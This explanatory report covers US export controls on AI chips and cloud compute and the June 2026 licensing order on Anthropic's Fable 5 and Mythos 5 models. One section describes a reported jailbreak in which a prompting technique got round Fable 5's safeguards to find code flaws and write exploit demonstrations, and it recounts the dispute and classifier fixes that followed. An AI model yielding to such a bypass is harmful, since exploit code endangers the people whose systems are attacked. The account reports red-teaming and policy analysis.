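The test catches smugglers who move hardware a long way, but even a perfect result doesn't show who is using the hardware. The owner of the 500 servers could sell them to another local company or rent them to a laboratory in Beijing, and the delay would be the same as long as the servers stayed in Malaysia.

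### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers choose whether to install the software, so it can help an honest company find a missing server but will not expose a buyer who intends to smuggle.

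The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version of the Act offered for the annual defence bill, would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. This could be a periodic inspection, a regular statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or a location test like those described above. The Secretary could demand different mechanisms in different regions and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

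In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The test relies on known physics, and network engineers routinely measure delays. A more reasonable concern is whether the test would work reliably on millions of chips whose owners may want to defeat it.

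Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports its location to an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking features or back doors, and Nvidia denied that they did. Huizenga's version tries to limit this concern by not directing the Secretary to require a kill switch or a location test that needs physical changes to the hardware.

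Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, and that the original deadline of 180 days has become a year. The June amendment weakened the committee's version further. Under the March text, the final rule had to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been moved. Under the June text, the Secretary "may" include that duty, so the final rule could leave companies free not to report such failures.

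Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. The bill includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress is on track to pass the bill within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

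BIS would then have to choose the mechanisms and run the system. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the additional work would require ten full-time staff, costing $12 million through 2031. Ten people are too few to inspect data centres around the world, which is a good reason to use the location test widely and visit only places where chips have stopped responding.

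## Verifying customers who rent computing power

Until November 2026, American export rules did little to stop the owner of the servers near Kuala Lumpur from renting them to a laboratory in Beijing. Chinese companies rented chips abroad openly and on a large scale.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples of Chinese companies using Nvidia chips. In December 2025 the internet company Tencent arranged to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors through a Japanese cloud company, in a $1.2 billion deal. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 processors of the same generation in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in South-East Asia. When Tan wrote in May 2026, all of this was legal, and so was renting chips inside the United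 States.

### Why renting a computer was not an export

In January 2009, BIS answered a company's question about whether the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) reasoned that selling computing capacity is a service and that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider was also not the exporter of the customer's results, because the customer got the main benefit from sending them abroad.

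Under the opinion, a provider that gave customers controlled software or unpublished manuals to help them connect would still be exporting those items. Americans also still could not knowingly help certain foreign missile programmes, or any chemical or biological weapons programme, even through a service outside the EAR.

The company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running or tell which machine was serving which user. BIS accepted this and excused such services from an existing ban on letting nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria use certain exported computers. That made sense for a service that spread small jobs across a changing pool of machines, but much less so for a customer that reserves 15,000 processors, because the operator knows which machines it has set aside.

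BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. When a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, no copy of the program leaves the server, so nobody exports software. BIS added that there might still be an export of technology. The lawyer DeButts (2014) groups these two opinions with a third, from 2011, in which BIS decided that a provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign employees who maintained servers holding customers' controlled data.

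BIS narrowed the gap slightly in May 2025 by warning that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew that the chips would train models for a Chinese-headquartered customer's weapons or military-intelligence work, though few suppliers would ever know that. Closing the gap for ordinary commercial customers meant either making cloud companies identify them or requiring a licence to serve them, and American officials have tried both.

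### Identification: the 2021 order and Egan and Heim's scheme

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, to counter foreign hackers who rented American servers. Using these servers made the hackers' traffic look domestic, and they abandoned the servers before investigators could obtain the records. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them.

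In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a scheme for AI in which cloud companies would verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would set the threshold high enough to exempt most customers and revise it as technology changed. It would also design the scheme with the industry and encourage other countries to adopt compatible rules, since customers could otherwise go to a provider abroad.

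The two plans require different checks because hackers and AI developers rent different amounts of computing power. A hacker may need one cheap server for a week, so checks meant to catch hackers have to cover small accounts. Checks meant for AI developers can exempt nearly all customers, because training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of expensive processors.

### The January 2024 proposal for cloud providers

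The Commerce Department combined the two aims in a rule it proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required every American IaaS provider to have a written programme for identifying foreign customers, whatever the size of the account. Providers would have had to ask all their customers for information to determine which were foreign. They would then have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to access the account. They would also have had to certify their programmes to the department every year.

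For a corporate customer, the provider would also have identified the beneficial owners, meaning individuals who owned at least 25 percent of the company or exercised substantial control over it. This test is close to the one banks use, so it could have missed the Shenzhen parent of the hypothetical Singapore company in the same way.

Foreign resellers, which buy computing power from an American provider and sell it on, would have needed their own identification programmes, and the American provider would have been responsible for making sure they had them. Otherwise, a customer could have avoided the check by buying from a reseller.

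Providers would also have had to tell the Commerce Department, within 15 days, about any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department put off the technical definition of such a model. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which had called for these reports, used an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations and some conditions about the cluster. An H200 running at 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million processor-hours, or nearly ten months on a cluster of 10,000 H200s.

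Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that a provider often cannot tell whether a customer is training a model. They also warned about the cost of checking small accounts, conflicts with foreign privacy laws, and the risk that honest foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States while hackers got past the checks with stolen identities. The objection about small accounts is strong, because a student renting a server for a few dollars a month poses no risk of training a dangerous model, and a hacker with a stolen passport might well pass the check. The objection about visibility is weaker for very large orders, because the provider at least knows how many processors it has reserved and how they are connected.

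The proposal seems to have gone no further. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described the rules as proposed that December and said the department might update them before the end of the year. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the mandate for the training reports, but his own 2021 order remained in place. In May 2026 Tan still called the cloud a "largely unregulated channel". Customer checks did become mandatory in one narrow case. The policy for H200 sales to China published in the Federal Register (2026) requires the Chinese buyer to screen its remote users.

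### Licensing the chips behind the service

The November 2026 rule's new section 744.24 controls the chips rather than making rented computing an export. The chips stay subject to the EAR after they leave the United States, and the section treats renting them to certain customers as an end use that needs a licence. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

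Suppose a server maker sells 500 servers, each with eight H200s, to a German cloud company with no Chinese owners. Germany is a favoured destination, so the sale would normally need no licence. But section 744.24 requires one if the seller knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Knowledge has its usual meaning in the EAR, so a seller that ignores strong evidence of a large Chinese customer may count as knowing.

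The control also covers indirect access, so putting another company between the data centre and the customer does not avoid it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In an arrangement like that, the data centre's direct customer may look entirely local.

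If the German company has no Chinese customers when the servers arrive, the sale can go ahead. If it signs up a laboratory in Beijing a year later, it may itself need a licence, because a change of end use counts as a transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale, so a second-hand buyer has the same duty.

Operators also cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, so a covered chip stays covered after a factory in Taiwan builds it into a server.

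Cloud companies with an American parent do not seem to be exempt from the licence requirement for renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, but it applies to the separate licence requirement for sending chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. An American cloud company could therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a licence and still need one to rent a large number of them to Alibaba.

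BIS will review applications case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company faces if it tries to buy the same chips for a subsidiary in Germany. The difference is defensible because an operator can still cut off a customer's access later.

### How many chips reach the threshold

BIS set the threshold for "significant" computing at 12,000,000 units of TPP. At about 15,800 each, it takes about 760 H200s to exceed this:

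12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is 95 servers, less than a fifth of the German company's order. Only 334 B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each, are needed to reach the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have a total TPP of 540 million, 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 processors are at about seven times the threshold if they perform like B200s.

TPP is a rate, so the threshold appears to depend on how much computing power a customer can use at once, regardless of the contract's length. Renting 800 H200s for a month would exceed it, but renting 700 for years would not.

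The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million processor-hours on H800s, an older Nvidia chip with roughly the H200's calculating speed. The same training would take about five months on 760 H200s. A customer just below the threshold could therefore train a model that needs as much computation as one of China's best from two years ago, but it would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that would have triggered a report under the 2024 proposal. BIS has set its limit well below the scale of today's largest training runs, which gives it some margin against customers who split their orders.

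### Customers who split their orders

The count covers a single data centre or a group of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The examples below use H200s and customers with Chinese parent companies.

| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One customer rents 800 chips at one site | 12.6 million | Yes |
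| One customer rents 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12.6 million | Yes |
| One customer rents 400 chips at each of two unlinked sites of the same operator | 6.3 million at each | Apparently not |
| One customer rents 400 chips from each of two unrelated operators | 6.3 million at each | Apparently not, unless the sites are linked |
| Two unrelated customers each rent 400 chips at one site | 6.3 million each, 12.6 million together | Depends on whether BIS adds customers together |

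The wording leaves it unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in one of the listed places, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest, which would make most sense if the combined total counts. A data centre with 20 small Chinese tenants could need a licence if their computing power is added together, but not if each tenant is counted separately. The firm names the threshold and the way BIS adds up sites as key issues for public comments.

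Splitting an order between unrelated operators seems to be the easiest way around the rule. A developer with 700 H200s at each of ten unlinked sites would have 7,000 in total, more than nine times the threshold. Training one model across those sites would be slower than in a single building, because the processors have to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slower. However, answering users' questions, generating training data and running many small experiments can be split between sites with little loss of speed.

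If the developer connected the ten sites to train one model, they might become linked data centres. But each operator would see only its own 700 processors and might not know about the other sites. Because the licence requirement depends on what an operator knows, ten honest operators could together supply a large Chinese training run without breaking this part of the rule. BIS could reduce the problem by collecting the names of large tenants from all operators and adding up the processors each one rents.

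### The exclusion for recommender systems

No licence is needed when the customer uses the chips for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses products for a shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. They are also an enormous business for companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, so without an exclusion the rule would have affected a lot of advertising and shopping.

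Both companies also build language models, and the processors that rank videos can also train those models, so an operator that relies on the exclusion has to know what its customer is running. It could ask the customer to certify the use, and check whether patterns of network traffic and power consumption match. Neither check is conclusive, because video-ranking systems and language models increasingly use similar designs, and some customers rent confidential computing so that the operator can't see what they run.

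BIS could have excluded particular chips instead, since a licence condition on hardware is easier to check than a promise about use. Tan suggests a similar approach for cloud controls in general, which would restrict access only to processors more powerful than ordinary services such as streaming and storage require. But big recommender systems run on powerful AI processors, so that approach would have restricted them too.

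### The 90 days for existing services

Data centres that were providing significant computing to these customers before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

The deadline affects many long contracts. Tan reports that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years. An operator that signed such a contract in 2025 may have borrowed money against it, and now has to stop the service, find another tenant or persuade BIS to license it. An operator that seeks a licence has to obtain it, not just apply for it, within the 90 days. If many operators apply at once, delays at BIS could cause some to miss the deadline.

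The wording of the threat suggests that BIS is less sure of its power over chips already abroad than over new shipments. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". An operator that won that argument might still lose its business, because a data centre that cannot buy new American chips will soon be uncompetitive. As with the foreign direct product rule, the threat to future supply probably matters more than a court's decision.

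### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

BIS can act without new legislation only because it already has authority over exported chips. It has much less power over chips that stay in the United States. As Tan explains, a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Section 744.24 does not appear to change this. If a Chinese developer needs 1,000 H200s, its supplier may therefore need a licence for a data centre in Johor but not for one in Virginia.

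The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by adding remote access to the law's definition of an export. BIS could then write rules for both foreign and American data centres and choose the thresholds. Cloud companies would have to verify that their customers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed, and BIS could impose civil and criminal penalties on companies that did not comply. The act would not require BIS to restrict anyone, but Tan notes that officials could still gain leverage in negotiations with China by threatening to use the authority.

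An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The current version passed the House in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the Senate version is S. 3519, sponsored by Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The Senate does not appear to have passed it. The November rule has made the bill somewhat less urgent by covering the foreign data centres that worried Congress most.

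Before the rule, Tan argued that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to use American ones. That may be less of a failure than it sounds, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from US cloud providers, and a court order takes effect more quickly in Virginia than in Johor. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies have preferred data centres in other countries. But surveillance doesn't prevent a customer from training a model and downloading the weights, so anyone who accepts BIS's reasons for the November rule should also want some limit on American data centres.

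### Effects on Chinese developers

Some companies began preparing before BIS published anything. In early November Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue should come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). BIS adopted a very different test. A large operator could earn 10 percent of its revenue from Chinese customers and still rent them many thousands of processors. Four days before the rule became public, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were hurrying to reserve capacity while they could.

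By 25 November, data centres in Asia were looking for American tenants to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newer processors, had fallen from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). A drop of 7 percent is modest for a market that may be losing some of its largest customers. Other customers may be ready to replace them, or most Chinese tenants may not have left yet because the 90 days have barely begun.

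The most detailed reports about developers come from people who spoke anonymously to the press. Z.AI, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but one person familiar with the matter said the new computing restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

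Those reports do not show that the rule has slowed anyone down. Z.AI was already late before the rule took effect, partly because American companies had become better at stopping it from training on their models' answers. Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows for licences and for orders below the threshold. Developers can also adapt. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

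The rule may affect new data centres as much as existing ones. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told partners in South-East Asia about a temporary suspension of shipments. The separate requirement for licences to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand probably explains much of the suspension, so the limits on remote access should not be treated as its only cause.

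### Can anyone enforce it?

Tan expects customers to hide behind shell companies, spread their work over several clusters and use virtual private networks (VPNs) to disguise their locations. BIS has too few staff to investigate every customer, so operators will have to do most of the checking, and they lose money whenever they turn a customer away.

VPNs are the least serious problem. They can fool a check based on internet addresses, but section 744.24 depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a VPN does not change. Shell companies are a bigger problem because the operator relies on the same ownership papers as a chip seller. BIS has told data centres to look for indirect Chinese ownership but has not given them the standard list of information that the 2024 proposal would have given American providers, so each operator has to decide for itself how much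 evidence is enough.

The operator has some advantages over a chip seller. Renting three hundred B300s, which is well above the threshold, would cost about $19 million a year at the late-November price. Someone has to pay that bill every month, and the operator can ask where the money comes from. It can also see who asks for technical help, and end the service if the customer's answers stop making sense.

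Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, though Tan notes that they are technically able to. To apply this rule, they could learn a good deal from business records, such as the number of processors rented, who owns the customer and where the payment comes from, without reading anyone's data. Only the recommender exclusion requires them to know what the computing is for.

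A dishonest operator is harder to deal with because it can report that its Chinese tenant is a local company, and it may be in a country whose government doesn't want to enforce American law. BIS's threat to restrict future shipments will worry an operator that plans to expand, but it will matter much less to one that already has all the chips it wants and expects to close in three years, when those chips will be out of date.

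### Pushing customers towards Chinese chips

Critics of cloud controls also worry that foreign data centres will buy Chinese processors to avoid American paperwork. Tan reports a forecast that the South-East Asian market for shared data-centre space will grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world over five to seven years. If those data centres filled with Chinese hardware, American companies would lose sales and the United States would lose the influence that comes from supplying the chips. Nvidia has long argued that access to American computing keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

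The danger is limited for now because Chinese manufacturers have too few advanced chips to meet demand at home, let alone equip data centres abroad. The early behaviour of the Asian operators also suggests that the danger is limited, since they responded to the rule by looking for American customers. An operator with a building full of Nvidia servers would lose a great deal by replacing them just to keep its Chinese tenants.

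The argument is stronger over a longer period, and for the Chinese developers themselves. A Chinese company that can rent B200s in Malaysia has little reason to struggle with less capable domestic chips and unfamiliar software. Once it loses that option, it becomes a Huawei customer and can help find and fix faults in Huawei's products. But Beijing was pressing its technology companies to use Chinese chips before the rule, so some of this would have happened anyway.

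Tan also compares cloud controls to a lever that Washington can pull only once. Threatening to cut off rented computing gives American negotiators something to bargain with, but doing so gives China a reason to become independent. The comparison is a little too strong, because BIS can still adjust the threshold or grant more licences in return for concessions. China also has leverage. It makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs, and when BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies in 2025, China responded by limiting rare-earth exports. Its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures again on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

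## The June 2026 order that treated model access as an export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two models made by Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops Claude. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everybody. The requirement lasted 18 days, and no other government seems to have applied a nationality rule to a hosted model. The order was much broader than BIS's November 2026 rule, which is built around chips and so does not affect a foreigner who only uses a hosted model.

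### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Fable 5 was for the public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful hacking work.

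Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. He told the company to apply for a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered foreigners inside the United States. Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The company disabled both models that evening and left its older ones running.

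This was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for transactions that would not require one under the general rules. These letters take effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment from supplying particular customers in China, often before it announced a wider restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A chip maker can comply with a letter like that by cancelling a few orders, but Lutnick's letter restricted access to two products for every foreigner in the world.

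### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Under the EAR, a "foreign person" is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. To apply that definition, Anthropic needed to know each user's citizenship or immigration status, but it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment card and internet address, none of which shows citizenship.

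| User | What a provider would typically see | Did the letter cover this user? |
|---|---|---|
| A French engineer living in Boston | An American card and internet address | Yes |
| An Indian with US permanent residence, also in Boston | An American card and internet address | No |
| An American on holiday in Paris | An American card and a French internet address | Apparently, if use abroad counts as sending the model abroad |
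| A Canadian working for a law firm in New York | The firm's account | Yes |

Blocking foreign internet addresses, though quick, would have left the French engineer connected. The Canadian is even harder to block, because the account belongs to an American company and the provider may not know which employee is using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised business customers to consider whether they needed their own controls on the nationality of AI users.

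The letter's wording on deemed exports also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The ban also shut out cyber defenders in allied countries, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes.

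Officials may have wanted a complete shutdown. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Lutnick that the company would have to take the model down, Lutnick reportedly answered that this was the point. Export law gives BIS power over what foreigners receive but not over what Americans use at home, so a nationality rule that nobody could apply in time was a way to get the model withdrawn for everyone.

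The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a provider could check nationality with proper notice. It shows only that a large provider could not do so in an evening for customers who had not been asked their nationality when they signed up. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer.

### The disputed bypass

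Lutnick said he was worried that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In a fuller account, summarised by Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said a company trusted by both sides had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and he presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

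The trusted company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. It also said that government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide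 range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

By 30 June Anthropic had studied Amazon's report and added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which may be what Sacks had in mind. But Anthropic said every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deny Chinese intelligence any capability described in the report.

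Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Its tests show that the reported examples were harmless, but they do not show what else the technique might have drawn out of a model with Mythos's abilities. Officials had reason to worry about that, but they have not published a worse example. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked them to lift the restrictions.

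The dispute between Anthropic and the administration made the government's explanation harder to trust. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said publicly that events kept proving the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

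### How access came back

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. Access returned in stages.

| Date | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released the models | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick sent the first letter | None | None |
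| 26 June | Lutnick exempted named organisations | None | Named organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifted the controls | None yet | Named organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public | Named organisations, with talks about adding more |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. An annex to Lutnick's second letter listed the organisations that could use it, which Anthropic described as American bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

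For these users the department had replaced a nationality test with a list of trusted organisations. A provider can apply the list immediately, because it knows which organisation holds each account. A Canadian analyst at an electricity company on the list could use the more dangerous model, while an American student could not use the safer one. The approach depends on each organisation controlling its staff, and it can't work for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

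Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both sets extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes those to an older model.

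In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick said he was lifting the controls because Anthropic had made three commitments: to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic separately offered to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for government tests.

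None of the three conditions requires Anthropic to find out who its users are. The government had barred access based on nationality, then accepted changes to what the model would do and what the company would report. An intelligence officer abroad could sign up for Fable 5 again on 1 July, so if foreign military intelligence was the real danger, this outcome is sensible only if the safeguards work.

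### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach a "military-intelligence end user", or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries.

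The countries named in the rule include China, Russia and Venezuela, but not France or Canada. Mayer Brown calls the order's worldwide requirement unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. A defender of the order could argue that diversion is a risk everywhere, because a Chinese intelligence officer might open an account from Paris under a false name. But that argument would extend a rule about named countries to the whole world for almost any online service, and it is hard to apply to a Canadian researcher in Anthropic's own office.

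Section 4817 is a better basis for a worldwide rule because it is not limited to military intelligence in a few countries. But the act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify the items for which the two models were necessary. Members of Congress also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed the section required. Kessler later confirmed that there was no interagency review and said an is-informed letter did not need one.

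Both provisions also apply only if there is an export, but BIS had told companies in three advisory opinions that remote use of computing or software was generally a service. Whether there is an export may depend on what the government considers the exported item. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, distinguished three possibilities.

| What counts as the export | Whom a licence rule would reach | Main difficulty |
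|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can reach the files | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular answers | Users who receive controlled technical information | Lutnick's letter covered the models, not kinds of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had treated remote use as a service |

There is a good case for controlling who gets a model's weights, since giving them to a foreign employee looks much like handing over a blueprint. It is also reasonable to control a model's answers if they explain how to build something on the control list. Neither argument would justify cutting off a Canadian lawyer who uses Fable 5 to summarise a contract.

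To treat access as an export, the department had to show that using a model "releases" it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tests this claim against BIS's rules. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code.

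The government could reply that distillation lets a foreign laboratory obtain part of the technology through access alone. The essay's answer is that BIS excludes an ordinary program's object code, the form that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good answer for most users, who never try to copy the model, but it is less convincing for an account that sends millions of carefully chosen questions. The department might have found a control on that kind of use much easier to defend than one on every foreigner.

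The essay also suggests that the EAR might not have covered Anthropic's model at all, because they do not apply to software that is already widely disseminated. That argument is hard to reconcile with the previous one, because Anthropic would have had to say both that its users never receive the model and that it had distributed the model widely.

If section 4817 covers the models at all, the order looks lawful as applied to foreign employees with access to the weights, but doubtful as applied to nearly everyone else. The Remote Access Security Act adds to the doubt, since Congress would hardly need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible but also wrote that it was far from clear whether remote use was an export.

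### A lawsuit without a ruling

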